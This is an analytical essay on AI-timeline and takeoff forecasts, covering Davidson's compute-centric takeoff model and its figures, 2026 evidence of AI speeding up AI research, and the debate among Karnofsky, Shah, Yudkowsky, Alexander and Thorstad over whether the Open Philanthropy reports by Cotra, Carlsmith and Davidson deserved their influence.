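Carlsmith warned that he had not worded the premises precisely enough for a prediction market, and that readers should hold the numbers "very lightly". He suspected that forecasts like his, which describe a very specific way for the future to go, usually turn out wrong. He also noted that the people he talked to most about the subject were friends and colleagues who already worried about it, and that he had chosen to work on it at Open Philanthropy because he worried about it too. He tried to adjust his probabilities for both problems but found it difficult. He published numbers anyway because a phrase such as "significant risk" would have been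 less clear about what he believed and harder to disagree with.

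## How the compute-centric report estimated the speed of takeoff

Carlsmith expected smaller AI failures to serve as warnings, but warnings help only if people have time to act on them. That time depends on the speed of takeoff, which Davidson set out to estimate. In the full *Takeoff speeds report*, he adds that a fast takeoff would leave researchers little time to study systems that resemble the dangerous ones but are still safe, and would make one company or country more likely to get far ahead of the rest.

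### What Davidson kept and what he added

Davidson kept the structure of the biological anchors report, in which developers can afford more computation each year while better algorithms reduce the amount they need. He raised Cotra's distribution for the training requirement by one order of magnitude, because AI that can do all cognitive tasks is a more demanding standard than transformative AI.

In Cotra's model, hardware and algorithms improve at set rates regardless of what AI can already do, so an AI system that could do half of all office work would not make the next one arrive sooner. In Davidson's model, the rates depend on how much research is done, and AI can do part of that research. AI also raises economic output, which leaves more money for training runs. Spending therefore grows faster, and hardware and algorithms improve faster, before anyone has built AI that can do everything.

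To model this, he needed a way to describe AI that is useful but still limited, and he chose the share of the world's cognitive tasks that AI could readily automate. A cognitive task is any part of a job that a person could do remotely or that happens in the brain, such as a plumber's choice of which pipe to check first. He weighted each task by how much people earned from doing it in 2020. AI could "readily" automate a task if employers could profitably make the necessary changes within a year and there were enough computers to run AI in place of everyone who does the task.

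AI that could automate 20% of these tasks could add about $10 trillion a year to a world economy of roughly $100 trillion. Davidson calls the choice of 20% fairly arbitrary. A single success, such as self-driving cars, might reach 5%, and at 50%, AI might already have transformed the economy.

Davidson's three-year takeoff refers to what AI could do, and employers might take much longer to use it. If AI systems do what their developers intend, he expects their use to take around ten years to spread from 20% to more than 95% of tasks, because of caution, ordinary delays and resistance from the workers they would replace.

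### The effective compute gap

Davidson measures the distance between the two milestones in effective compute, which combines three quantities:

effective compute = efficiency of algorithms × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent on the training run

If algorithms become twice as efficient, effective compute doubles, just as it would if the developer bought twice as many chips. The effective compute gap is how many times more effective compute it takes to train AI that can do all cognitive tasks than AI that can do 20% of them. Tom Davidson's best guesses are 10³⁶ FLOP for the first and 10³² FLOP for the second, using 2020 algorithms, so the gap is a factor of 10⁴.

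Davidson describes the evidence for this figure as weak. GPT-3 took about 300 times as much computation to train as GPT-2. He guessed that two more jumps of that size might take AI from 20% of tasks to all of them, which implies a gap of about five orders of magnitude. Evidence from human brains suggests a smaller gap. A 10% larger brain is associated with about five extra IQ points, and if that relationship held much further, a brain ten times as large would add 120 IQ points. A model ten times as large needs about 100 times as much computation to train, so a gap of two orders of magnitude might be enough.

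The comparison with brains treats intelligence as a single scale, although AI can be far better than people at some tasks and far worse at others. A system that remembers everything and never sleeps might be able to do a fifth of all work long before it could do the rest. But a fifth of a job is hard to automate when its tasks depend on one another. If businesses have no time to reorganize, AI may be of little use to them until it can do nearly the whole job, and the gap between automating a fifth of work and automating all of it would then be small.

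### How AI speeds up its own development

The model advances in short time steps. At each step, the effective compute of the largest training run determines what share of tasks AI can do. Davidson estimates the compute needed only for 20% and 100% of tasks, so he interpolates between them.

Automation then raises the amount of research. If AI does half of the research tasks, people can concentrate on the other half, and each remaining task gets twice as many people. Research output at least doubles. It can rise further, because AI systems may do far more work on their tasks than people ever did, but the tasks that people still do hold it back. With Davidson's best guess for the strength of this bottleneck, automating a share x of the tasks multiplies output by an amount between these limits:

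1 / (1 − x) and 1 / (1 − x)³

For half of the tasks, the limits are two and eight. Even an unlimited number of AI systems could not raise output more than eightfold while people did the other half. Physical equipment is another bottleneck. Davidson guessed that unlimited AI labor with no additional equipment would raise economic output about sixfold and speed up hardware research about a hundredfold. In research on algorithms, the scarce equipment is the chips used to run experiments.

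More research doesn't produce proportionally faster progress for long, since researchers tend to find the easiest improvements first. Davidson fitted these relationships to historical data:

growth of algorithmic efficiency = 1.25 × growth of all algorithm research to date

growth of FLOP per dollar = 5 × growth of all hardware research to date

Suppose researchers have done ten years' worth of work at their present pace. Another year adds 10% to the total. Ten years later, a year at the same pace adds only 5%, so progress is half as fast. The amount of research done each year therefore has to keep growing to keep progress steady.

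Until AI can do much of the research, growth comes from rising budgets. Davidson assumes that investors and governments "wake up" to the value of AI when it can readily automate 6% of tasks. Human research effort then grows by 25% a year for algorithms and 17% for hardware, and worldwide spending on AI chips doubles about every three years. The largest training run's share of the world's chips triples each year until it reaches a cap. He based such figures on precedents like wartime munitions production. A 2025 rerun of the model replaced some of his inputs with measured values.

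### Crossing the gap at a constant and at a rising speed

Davidson roughly estimates that human investment alone would increase effective compute by about half an order of magnitude, or threefold, each year. At that rate, a gap of four orders of magnitude would take 4 / 0.5 = 8 years to cross.

Now suppose that AI can do another 20% of research tasks after each order of magnitude, and that progress speeds up by a factor of 1 / (1 − x), the lower limit, where x is the share of tasks AI can do at the start of the stage.

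| Order of magnitude | Share of tasks automated at the start | Orders of magnitude per year | Years needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 20% | 0.63 | 1.6 |
| Second | 40% | 0.83 | 1.2 |
| Third | 60% | 1.25 | 0.8 |
| Fourth | 80% | 2.5 | 0.4 |

The crossing takes four years instead of eight, and the last stage takes less than five months. The example leaves out diminishing returns, which would slow progress, and the extra work that large numbers of AI systems could do, which would speed it up. In Davidson's simulations, automation shortens the takeoff by a factor of about 2.5.

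### The results

With Davidson's best guess for every input, the full model gives a takeoff of about 12 years without automation and five years with it. The 12-year figure is higher than the rough estimate of eight because the full model includes more obstacles to turning money into progress.

Davidson and Epoch AI then ran 10,000 simulations, drawing each input from a range around his best guess. The median takeoff fell to about three years, for two reasons. They redrew the inputs whenever the values implied that AI could already automate more than 1% of the economy or 5% of AI research, which lowered the median gap to 3.3 orders of magnitude. In some simulations, they also assumed that AI research was easier to automate than other work.

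They repeated the exercise with a much lower training requirement:

| | Requirements based on Cotra's | Lower requirements (median 10³¹ FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Takeoff, 10th percentile | 0.8 years | 0.5 years |
| Takeoff, median | 2.9 years | 1.7 years |
| Takeoff, 90th percentile | 12.5 years | 6.1 years |
| Median year of full automation | 2043 | 2033 |

The takeoff figures cover only simulations in which full automation becomes possible by 2100. Davidson gives the 90th percentile in the first column as about 11 years in his text but 12.5 in his table.

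He compares 2043 with the biological anchors method's median of 2053. He estimates that AI's help before full automation brings the date forward by about six years, and faster growth in spending by about two. Other changes to the model also shift the date. For example, a developer can sometimes make up for a smaller training run by letting the finished system think for longer, and including this brings his best-guess date forward by about five years.

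Takeoff can be slow even if full automation arrives early. If the requirement for full automation stays the same but the gap is wider, AI that can do 20% of tasks arrives sooner and has longer to speed up research. Someone who knows only that Davidson's date is earlier than Cotra's can't tell whether to expect a fast takeoff.

Davidson used his judgment to adjust the simulated results and get his own forecast. He added about ten percentage points to the chance that takeoff would last less than a year, mostly because progress might come in a sudden jump. He also lengthened takeoffs in general by about 30% to allow for delays in developing and deploying AI. His median remained three years. He expected the next step, from full automation to AI that far surpasses people at nearly everything, to take less than a year unless people deliberately slowed it down.

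### Objections to the model

The training requirement for full automation affects the speed of takeoff most, followed by the size of the gap, and nobody has a good way to measure either. Davidson himself sets out a case for a slow takeoff. Training on short tasks might be enough to automate much valuable work, while the rest requires training on long tasks and more than 100,000 times as much computation. AI also took decades to go from weak to world-class play in chess, checkers and Go. He replies that investment in game-playing programs didn't surge in the same way and that AI didn't help to improve them. The economy also depends on the range of ability among people who get paid for their work, which is narrower than the range from beginner to champion.

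His formula for effective compute may be wrong to treat better algorithms and more chips as interchangeable. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) cite work by Hans Gundlach and others, who found that algorithmic progress has mostly benefited very large training runs. If that is a general rule, AI researchers could invent much better algorithms that are of little use until someone builds more chips. Alternatively, people may have found algorithms suited to large runs because they were planning such runs, and would have found different ones if chips had been scarce.

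The model also leaves out training data, which Davidson accepts as a limitation. Good data could run out. He thinks including data could make takeoff slower or faster, depending on how quickly developers can get more. Today's methods might also never learn to reason about unfamiliar situations, however much computation they use. That would be more damaging, because the framework assumes that some amount of computation would have been enough with the algorithms of 2020.

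Under other arguments for a longer median, the feedback loop still operates, but more slowly. Automation might add less to economic output than the model assumes, which would leave less money for training runs. Developers could offset this by attracting a larger share of output. A Chinese invasion of Taiwan could also cut off the supply of advanced chips.

Researchers also duplicate one another's work. The model accounts for this by raising research effort to the power of 0.7, so doubling effort makes progress about 1.6 times as fast. If the power is 0.1, doubling effort makes progress only 7% faster, and the best-guess date for full automation on the model's website moves from 2040 to 2045. But such a severe penalty may not be right for AI assistance, because a tool that makes every researcher twice as fast doesn't create the duplication that comes from hiring twice as many.

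Davidson returned to bottlenecks with three economists in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026). They conclude that bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth if AI takes over tasks fast enough. In a simple simulation, fully automating software research and 5% of the work in other sectors sends growth towards infinity within six years. The philosopher Toby Ord argues that such growth is harder to achieve than these models suggest, because each trip around the feedback loop takes time, and growth can't head towards infinity unless that time shrinks rapidly towards zero. His point is weaker against the 2023 report, since a three-year takeoff doesn't require infinite growth.

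### Whether AI is speeding up AI research in 2026

When Davidson published his report, estimates of AI's effect on AI research were almost entirely forecasts. He guessed that by the time AI could automate 20% of the world's cognitive tasks, it would have automated 20% to 40% of those in AI research, and that this would speed up progress by a factor of 1.3 to 1.8. Developers have since begun to publish measurements of the effect.

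Anthropic, the company that develops the AI system Claude, has published several figures on AI's role in its own research and programming. Claude writes 80% of the company's code, up from less than 5% before it released its programming tool Claude Code, according to *RSI Is the New AGI*. Cunningham and colleagues cite two more results from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. Engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. In a comparison of decisions about how to proceed with AI research, Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for Claude models from 2025. Anthropic's researchers estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive.

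If research as a whole had sped up fourfold, Davidson's formulas would imply that AI was already doing 37% to 75% of the research tasks. The measurements don't show such a speedup. Engineers can write eight times as much code without making eight times as many discoveries, and researchers spend much of their time waiting for experiments that need scarce chips. People are also poor judges of their own productivity. Technical workers in another survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and a 2025 study found that AI had made experienced programmers less productive.

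Spending on AI tools has risen. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) reproduces an OpenAI chart in which the median researcher's daily use of AI rises from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 in late August. OpenAI evidently finds the tools worth paying for, but the chart doesn't measure how much faster its research goes.

METR, an organization that measures what AI systems can do, tested six AI models on a research task without human help. The task was to speed up the training of a small language model, which enthusiasts had already made 33 times faster in 82 steps. Each AI model could spend up to $10,000. The Decoder reports that AI agents had made only small contributions so far. The test was demanding because people had already found the easy improvements, but the same is true of much of the research that AI would take over in Davidson's model.

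Cunningham and colleagues ask how strong the feedback would have to be for progress to keep accelerating even if the number of researchers and the supply of chips stopped growing. They measure AI capabilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. They estimate that 1% more research eventually makes algorithms about 1% more efficient, which raises the score by about 0.065 points. For progress to keep accelerating, that 0.065-point gain must increase research by at least 1%, or about 15% per point.

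They estimate that the actual figure is about 9%. Claude gained 16 points between February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers more productive, and Claude Opus 4.8. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point, and 15% would have required a gain of about tenfold. They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, so the true number may be below 9%. But 9% is an average over the whole period, and they expect the effect of each additional point to be growing.

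The threshold is as uncertain as the estimate. It is based on the assumption that algorithms become three times as efficient each year. Cunningham and colleagues also list a 2026 estimate of tenfold progress. Using that figure and leaving everything else unchanged lowers the threshold to about 7%, below their 9%. In a note published by METR (2026), two of the authors called the calculation "very loose" and said they couldn't rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

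Even if the feedback is still too weak to sustain itself, takeoff could be fast. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) makes the general point that rapid progress can occur without self-amplification, and that self-amplification can begin before any acceleration is visible. In Davidson's model, budgets and hardware keep growing while AI helps, so the gap can close without a self-sustaining loop. He may also have underestimated progress in algorithms. Like Cotra, he assumed that their efficiency had been doubling every two and a half years. If it triples every year, as Cunningham and colleagues assume, better algorithms alone add almost half an order of magnitude a year. Davidson expected about that much from algorithms, hardware and spending together before any help from AI.

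## The case that the reports were reused because they had earned it

Cotra, Carlsmith and Davidson all said that their results depended heavily on guesses. People who think the reports deserved their influence accept this, but argue that a rough estimate with visible reasoning is good enough for many purposes, and that nobody had anything better at the time. Their argument is mostly about the biological anchors report, so the case for the other two is thinner.

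### Bounding and pinpointing

In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* (2021), Karnofsky agreed with most of the criticisms he had heard. He thought transformative AI almost certainly wouldn't come from the single enormous training run in Cotra's model. He expected narrow systems to spread through the economy first, attracting money and generating data, until some combination of them could automate enough of science. He also thought a breakthrough might make that run unnecessary.

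A climate model, as Karnofsky understands it, is meant to pinpoint a temperature by including a best guess for every major factor that could make the future warmer or cooler. Cotra's model leaves out factors that will almost certainly matter, so it can't pinpoint a year, but it can show that some views are hard to defend. Suppose developers will be able to afford a brute-force method by 2060. If the method works, someone will probably have used it by then or found a cheaper one. The date when it becomes affordable is therefore an upper bound on the date of arrival, though a soft one, because the method might fail or something other than computation might cause a delay.

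Karnofsky combined this reasoning with informal judgment about the missing factors. For three years, he gave his own probability of transformative AI and the range of views he could sympathize with:

| Transformative AI by | Karnofsky's probability | Range he could sympathize with |
|---|---|---|
| 2036 | At least 10% | 10% to 50% |
| 2060 | 50% | 25% to 75% |
| 2100 | About 67% | 33% to 90% |

Cotra projected that by 2060 developers could afford to train models ten times the size of a human brain on tasks where even one attempt takes a huge amount of computation. Researchers would also have had 40 years to solve the other problems. Karnofsky couldn't see what would justify a probability below 25%. He would normally have said 60% to 65% for 2060, but he lowered it to 50% because he thought such a dramatic claim carried a burden of proof.

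Bounds like these are enough for some decisions. A funder who wants to know whether AI deserves attention now can act on "at least 10% by 2036". Karnofsky later wrote that a chance of 10% to 50% had felt like plenty to motivate urgent action. The same bounds are little help in choosing between a project that would produce results in 2040 and one that would do so in 2055. Karnofsky's defense doesn't apply to anyone who quoted 2052 as the expected date, because they were pinpointing.

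His argument from affordability also supports only the lower bound of each range. If developers can afford a method that works, the probability of transformative AI by that date can't be very low. But it could be much higher than the model implies, since someone might find a cheaper method at any time. Karnofsky stopped at 50% for 2036 for a separate reason: every case he had heard for such an early date needed several uncertain things to go right. A commenter replied that the case against 2036 needed just as many. For example, AI systems would have to fail to transfer skills from short tasks to long ones, and researchers would have to fail to find a method that needed less data. Karnofsky answered that people could have made a similar argument in 1970 or 1990.

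The upper end has aged badly. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs*, an online discussion that Yudkowsky opened in December 2025, Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI above 50% by 2036, and even by about 2031. He would have had trouble sympathizing with that view in 2021.

### Karnofsky's reply to Yudkowsky

Yudkowsky had attacked the report in December 2021, arguing that brains and computers use computation so differently that we can't infer how much an AI system will need from how much a brain uses. He pointed out that a brain also runs on about 20 watts, yet nobody expects human-level AI to arrive when computers can draw 20 watts. Karnofsky replied, in a comment Alexander quotes in *Biological Anchors*, that he would be interested in watts if, as with computation, AI improved steadily as it used more of them and showed insect-like abilities at roughly the power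 an insect uses.

Yudkowsky also rejected the soft upper bound because it assumes that the brute-force method would work. He suspected that a system like GPT-3, scaled up to the size of a brain, would plateau not far above GPT-3's level. Karnofsky thought that something fairly close to existing methods, with decades of further innovation, probably would work. Much of their dispute depends on whether the method would work, because otherwise it can't provide an upper bound. Neither of them could settle that question in 2021.

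For decades, forecasters had also been predicting that AI was about 30 years away, and Yudkowsky found it suspicious that Cotra's date fitted the pattern. Karnofsky replied that her report didn't commit its readers to any date, although many people treated it as the standard forecast. His own median was 40 years away, and several people he knew had medians of 15 years or less based on their own interpretations of her analysis. He added that if people expected AI soon on grounds unrelated to biology, the report gave them no reason to change their minds.

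### Better than the alternatives

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah went further in the December 2025 discussion. Adapting Winston Churchill's line about democracy, he called this family of models "the worst form of timelines prediction, except all those other approaches" that people have tried. Shah once worked at a research center that Open Philanthropy funded, so he isn't a neutral judge, but others can check how these models compare with the alternatives.

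Another participant compared forecasts of training costs. Cotra had predicted training runs costing $1 billion by 2025. In 2022, a group of superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments, expected the largest run to cost $35 million in 2024, $100 million in 2030 and $300 million in 2050. Cotra's explicit model predicted this input far better than the superforecasters did. The comparison doesn't show that she was also better at predicting when transformative AI will arrive.

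Shah agrees that Cotra's dates were too late. He attributes this to her model leaving out how AI could speed up AI research, and credits Open Philanthropy with pointing out the omission itself in Davidson's report. The omission probably explains only part of the error, since Davidson's model includes this feedback and its median of 2043 is only ten years earlier than hers. Shah thinks a probability of about 10% for the danger from AI still looks fine, because little empirical evidence has come in. If so, the evidence has neither refuted nor confirmed Carlsmith's estimate.

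### Alexander's verdicts in 2022 and 2026

In 2022, Alexander was only half persuaded. *Biological Anchors* includes a parody in which a Victorian scientist notices that the moon travels through space, extrapolates the growth in ship length, and predicts that spaceships will arrive when a ship is as long as the moon is wide. With some fudging, this gives 2052. The scientist is wrong because space travel depends on understanding rockets, not on size. AI might likewise depend on understanding how to make a machine think.

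He thought Cotra had a partial answer, because computation can substitute for understanding. With an enormous amount of computation, a program could play Go by searching through every possible game. Finding a cleverer method is then a way of saving computation, and her model counts those savings as algorithmic progress.

Two other points influenced Alexander more. One was a list of comparisons between natural and human designs, in which nature was usually ahead by no more than a few orders of magnitude. The other was the researcher Carl Shulman's argument that progress in AI mostly follows the supply of computation, which Alexander took to mean that researchers find new methods once they have enough computation to experiment with. The report barely changed his mind ("I do not make an update of literally zero upon reading it"), partly because the date it forecast was close to the average of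 two other forecasts he already trusted.

By February 2026 he was more impressed. AI had improved mainly through more computation, as Cotra had assumed, and no new paradigm had replaced deep learning. Her forecasts of spending and prices had also been fairly close. But according to Astral Codex Ten, her date was about twenty years too late, mainly because she underestimated algorithmic progress.

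Alexander also gave Yudkowsky credit for expecting AI before the 2050s. Yudkowsky had reasoned that if deep learning would take that long, someone would probably find a faster approach first. This is very close to the argument for treating Cotra's date as a soft upper bound, and if it was one, her best guess should have been earlier. She kept it as her central estimate to allow for obstacles she had left out, and Karnofsky chose an even later date. Both adjustments now look like mistakes to anyone who shares Alexander's view of the timing.

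His verdict on the date is provisional, because transformative AI hasn't arrived. One participant in the 2025 discussion still had a median of about 2045 for AI that meets Cotra's definition, and considered 2050 reasonable.

### Borrowing a model that others can take apart

Most organizations could not have produced such a forecast themselves. Shah recalls that Open Philanthropy's investigations generally took more than a year, including a long final stage of expert review. An engineer on the takeoff report says Davidson had the basic model in a spreadsheet by December 2021, then spent a year adding features, responding to feedback and checking that the results were robust. A five-person group that wants to train AI safety researchers can't spend years forecasting when AI will arrive before it starts.

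In *Minimal-trust investigations*, Karnofsky says that most of his beliefs rest on trusting other people. For example, he brushes his teeth twice a day but has never read a study on whether it works. On many subjects, an organization can defer to a consensus among experts. In *AI Timelines*, Karnofsky discusses why there is no robust consensus on when transformative AI will arrive. Without one, an organization might reasonably choose the most thorough analysis it can find.

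An explicit model also lets people who reuse it reject one input and keep the rest. Alexander cut Cotra's spending ceiling to a tenth and assumed a slower fall in the price of computation and faster algorithmic progress. With these and other changes, the median moved from 2052 to about 2065. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who later worked on the scenario *AI 2027*, went through the same spreadsheet input by input and got a median of about 2030. He argued that even someone who thinks data is the bottleneck can use the model, by raising the training requirement and making it fall more slowly.

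Nobody can do this with a hunch. Yudkowsky avoided naming years, so participants in the 2025 discussion had to infer his expectations from a half-joking bet and a tweet. He replied that saying "I don't know" is better than saying a lot of wrong things. That may be right for a critic, but a funder still has to decide how much to spend on AI this year.

The same flexibility may also have let people fit Cotra's model to dates they already believed. Yudkowsky asked Kokotajlo why, if the model could give 2030 or 2050 equally well, people didn't admit that they started with an intuition and chose the parameters to match. Kokotajlo agreed that people tend to fit models to their intuitions, but said that working with this one had changed his. The model did at least show which inputs he and Cotra disagreed on, though a reader who copied her median without opening the spreadsheet would not have learned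 this.

### Whether the best available argument is good enough

Shah had admitted that the argument behind the biological anchors was "kind of crazy" in an absolute sense. Another participant asked whether it would be a mistake to rely on it heavily, even if it was the best argument anyone had. People can construct crazy arguments for any date, so a crazy argument for 2050 is hardly evidence for that date. A detailed model can be the clearest hypothesis available and still be very unlikely to be true.

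Some numbers show what is at stake. Suppose someone starts with a 20% probability of transformative AI by 2050, while Cotra's model gives 47%. If they think there is a 5% chance that her model is broadly right, and would otherwise stay at 20%, their new probability is:

0.05 × 47% + 0.95 × 20% ≈ 21%

If they give it a 50% chance of being broadly right, the answer is about 34%. The report matters a great deal in the second case and hardly at all in the first.

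Shah accepted the reasoning but said "crazy" had been too strong. He gave the framework a "medium" probability of being a generally good way to think about the subject, though he expected many details to change. He also thought it was clearer and more informative than anything else he knew of, including people's intuitions about how close AI is. People who start with only vague opinions can learn a lot from the first argument that has some connection to reality.

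He applied the same reasoning to action. He said people should look for plans that work whatever the timeline, but that such plans may forgo a lot of value, and that doing nothing is also a choice. His example was Open Philanthropy between 2016 and 2020, when it saw weak arguments for a real chance of AI within two decades and prepared seriously for it. The example supports acting on weak arguments in general, but it offers less support for Cotra's report, because the foundation had taken that position four years before she released it.

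The method's weakest point is its assumption that the gap between natural and human designs is roughly the same in different fields, and Shah called the support for this "very small and fragile". That support came from an eight-page document whose choice of measurements he couldn't have reproduced, so he was deferring to its authors. He would have been more confident if someone had added more examples, or repeated the comparison for the technology of 1950 or 2000 to see whether the gap stayed constant. But he thought that few people could do this work and that most of them had better things to do.

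### What the defense has to show

Shah said that even someone who finds the report useful would usually be wrong to adopt its probability distribution directly or to not look into other arguments. His defense therefore covers people who treated the report as a loose constraint and adjusted it or weighed it against other evidence. It can explain the reuse in general only if most people who relied on the report did this, not just readers like Shah and Kokotajlo who knew it well.

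The case for the reports also depends on reviewers having examined the inputs that could change the answer most, including those on which the author had spent the least time. *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* found that credible experts had reviewed all but two of the Open Philanthropy reports behind Karnofsky's forecasts. But a neuroscientist could approve the estimate of how much computation the brain does without considering how fast algorithms improve.

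## The case that the reports were reused because they were convenient

Critics think convenience explains much of the reuse. In 2021, an organization that needed a date for transformative AI could take one from Cotra's biological anchors report, along with a long justification and the name of a large funder, whether or not her method was any good. Critics have mostly criticized that report, and to a lesser extent the power-seeking report, but they disagree about what is wrong with either.

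### Yudkowsky's objection to the method

In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), Yudkowsky argued against biological comparisons through a series of imaginary conversations with forecasters. One is with Hans Moravec, a roboticist who in 1988 used the retina to estimate that a brain performs 10¹³ operations per second. Moravec expected supercomputers to match this by about 2010 and human-level AI to follow immediately. The supercomputers arrived in 2008, but human-level AI did not follow.

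Yudkowsky thought the arrival date of advanced AI depends on how much computation people can afford, how much they know about building AI, and how much computation they need at each level of knowledge. Forecasters can graph only the first, and he thought they couldn't work out the other two from the brain. Cotra had corrected an obvious omission in Moravec's estimate by counting the computation needed for training, but Yudkowsky thought she had merely replaced one irrelevant biological quantity with another.

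Cotra's model does allow for growing knowledge, since the training requirement halves every two to three years. Yudkowsky replied that this treats progress as reducing the computation needed by a fixed method. If that were right, researchers could have reproduced any AI system of 2021 with the techniques of 2006 and about 50 times as much computation. He found this absurd, because in 2006 people had no standard way of turning much more computation into much better results. In the dialogue he imagined, Open Philanthropy protests that its model fits the past very well, but Yudkowsky left its explanation blank because he couldn't predict what it would be.

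His example shows that assuming a steady halving time can fail badly when researchers change methods. The example matters less when they keep the same method, as they largely have since 2020.

Yudkowsky also thought Cotra's dates were too late. The imaginary foundation objects that if her estimate is uninformative, he can't know which way it is wrong. He concedes that the objection has some merit, but replies that her method tells us very little and that his own view of AI, which doesn't depend on her method, implies an earlier date.

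Rapid progress since 2021 supports his view of the date, but it doesn't show that the method was worthless. Astral Codex Ten reports that Davidson's version of the model, given measured growth rates, produces a date of about 2030, close to what many forecasters now expect. This match would be a surprising coincidence if the framework had no connection to reality. But some of those forecasters developed their views using the same framework, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

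### The conclusion an institution can accept

Even if Yudkowsky was right about the method, that wouldn't explain why people relied on the report. In the online discussion he opened in December 2025, he blamed the institution behind the report more than Cotra, because he holds the people who select and reward analysts more responsible than the analysts. In a 2026 comment on LessWrong, he argued that any bureaucracy can get someone to write a 169-page report full of equations and graphs, and that the job somehow goes to a person who sincerely reaches a conclusion that doesn't shock the bureaucracy.

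He illustrated this with an old story about an engineer who fixes a machine by making one chalk mark and charges $500, of which $5 is for the mark and $495 is for knowing where to put it. Ordering a long report is the $5 part, and reaching the right conclusion is the $495 part. Readers can judge a report's length more easily than whether its conclusion is right. Yudkowsky had similarly written in 2021 that presenting many alternative calculations would probably give the report more authority, even if they all shared the same mistake.

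This could happen without any dishonesty. Suppose a foundation could choose among ten analysts whose honest median forecasts for AI range from 2030 to 2100. If its leaders expect AI around 2050 and choose the analyst who seems most sensible to them, the report's median will probably be close to 2050, even if nobody pressures its author.

Some evidence fits this account. Cotra's model supported the view about 2036 that Open Philanthropy already held, and her median surprised Karnofsky less than a median of 2030 would have. But a good investigation would also have supported that view if it was correct, so we can't tell from the agreement which of these happened.

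Earlier dates were also common among people close to the foundation. In 2017, eight people at the Future of Humanity Institute, a research center in Oxford, independently plotted their timelines. Their medians ranged from 2024 to 2079, and the middle value was 2034. One participant in the 2025 discussion recalled that Cotra's footnotes mentioned advisers who expected AI sooner than she did.

Yudkowsky's charge is hard to test, because almost any conclusion an institution accepts can be described afterwards as one that didn't shock it. The charge would be more convincing if Open Philanthropy had shelved reports with more alarming conclusions, but he didn't give an example of one. In the 2025 discussion, he also criticized Carlsmith's 5% estimate, which he thinks is too low because Carlsmith multiplied so many stages. He believed that views like Cotra's and Carlsmith's had controlled the foundation's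 grants, which is a separate claim and needs its own evidence.

### Averaging doubtful anchors

Alexander's 2026 retrospective partly defended Cotra's method, and a critique on LessWrong answered him the same month. The critic's subject was the kind of estimate that multiplies several rough guesses. Suppose an estimate has five factors and each guess is wrong by a factor of two, or 0.3 orders of magnitude. Some guesses will be too high and others too low, so the typical error in the result is:

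√5 × 0.3 ≈ 0.67 orders of magnitude

That is less than a factor of five, which is impressive for guesswork. But if one of the guesses is wrong by a factor of a thousand, the result will probably be wrong by about as much. The critic used the technique to estimate the number of car dealerships in the United States and was off by a factor of ten.

Cotra didn't know which of six hypotheses was right, so she gave each a weight and averaged their answers. This differs from averaging noisy measurements of the same thing, which can help because the noise partly cancels. The critic accepts that weighting hypotheses can work, but only if the process that generates them is sound. He thought the evolution anchor showed that it wasn't, because most of the computation in that anchor comes from nematodes, and he couldn't see what the thinking of individual worms had to do with how humans evolved.

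Alexander had replied to such doubts that the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel out. The critic compared this to an economist who forecasts 2.5% growth after including a 10% chance that Christ returns and ends all work, and a 10% chance that aliens arrive and share their technology. These might cancel out too, but you would still doubt the economist. The critic admitted that the comparison was hyperbolic.

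Alexander is right that the worms did little to distort the median. But if removing the unusual anchors barely changes the median, those anchors also give it little support. A reader who sees six anchors and a date in the middle may think all six support that date, when it comes from a weighting that balances early anchors against late ones.

Averaging also cannot correct an error in the growth rates, because they affect every anchor. In a related objection that Astral Codex Ten quotes, Hobbhahn had argued that Cotra's forecast was probably too confident because she entered important growth rates as single values instead of ranges.

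A commenter on the critique said he had faced similar uncertainty in 2015, when his employer wanted an estimate of the market for carbon fiber in cars ten years later. Reasonable assumptions gave answers that differed by more than a factor of a thousand, so he persuaded his bosses to publish no number. Instead, he described the possible developments and how a company could respond to each. Cotra could likewise have released her model without a best guess. Readers would then have had to choose their own inputs, which is more work than copying a median.

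### Critics who think the reports exaggerate the danger

Thorstad, the philosopher who criticized the power-seeking theorems, also objects to how effective altruists produce research. In *Epistemics (Part 1: Introduction)* (2023), he argues that a funder can unintentionally skew published opinion by noticing and rewarding work that appeals to it. Yudkowsky gives a similar account of how an institution gets a report it can accept.

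Thorstad is also concerned about how effective altruists publish their work. An academic journal sends a paper to independent specialists, who are usually anonymous to the author and can recommend that the editor reject it. Effective altruists often publish on forums or through foundations instead. When they do commission reviews, he writes, the reviewers often lack doctorates, share the movement's outlook and can't reject the work or demand changes. In a later post, he added that Open Philanthropy tended to tell authors who their reviewers were, and that he had never heard of it scrapping a report after bad reviews. In the comments on *EA organizations should pay experts to peer review their paper drafts* (2026), he said that some of the academic reviews Open Philanthropy commissioned had been unenthusiastic and that it hadn't always acted on them.

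Thorstad worries that authors who mostly cite one another's unrefereed work can create a false sense of consensus. One of his papers lists works that defend concerns about existential risk from AI, and it puts Carlsmith's and Cotra's reports under "policy reports", separate from academic papers. Someone who counted citations without making that distinction could easily overestimate how much independent checking the claims had received.

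Thorstad's evidence that peer review works includes studies in which referees' scores predicted later citations of a paper or of a funded project's results. Citations are a poor test here, because the question is whether people cite these reports for good reasons. In the 2026 discussion, another commenter said that several organizations had tried journal review and found it disappointing. He mentioned slow decisions and difficulty finding relevant experts. He recalled that one paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Yudkowsky's organization, took a long time to publish and gained little in quality or prestige, though he wasn't sure he remembered correctly.

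Academics may not want to scrutinize the reports either. Thorstad says journals most often reject his criticisms of effective altruism because referees or editors consider the views he criticizes too weak to deserve a reply. One editor feared that publishing a rebuttal would make those views look legitimate. Referees with this attitude might have rejected Cotra's report, but they probably wouldn't have told her that her forecast date was too late.

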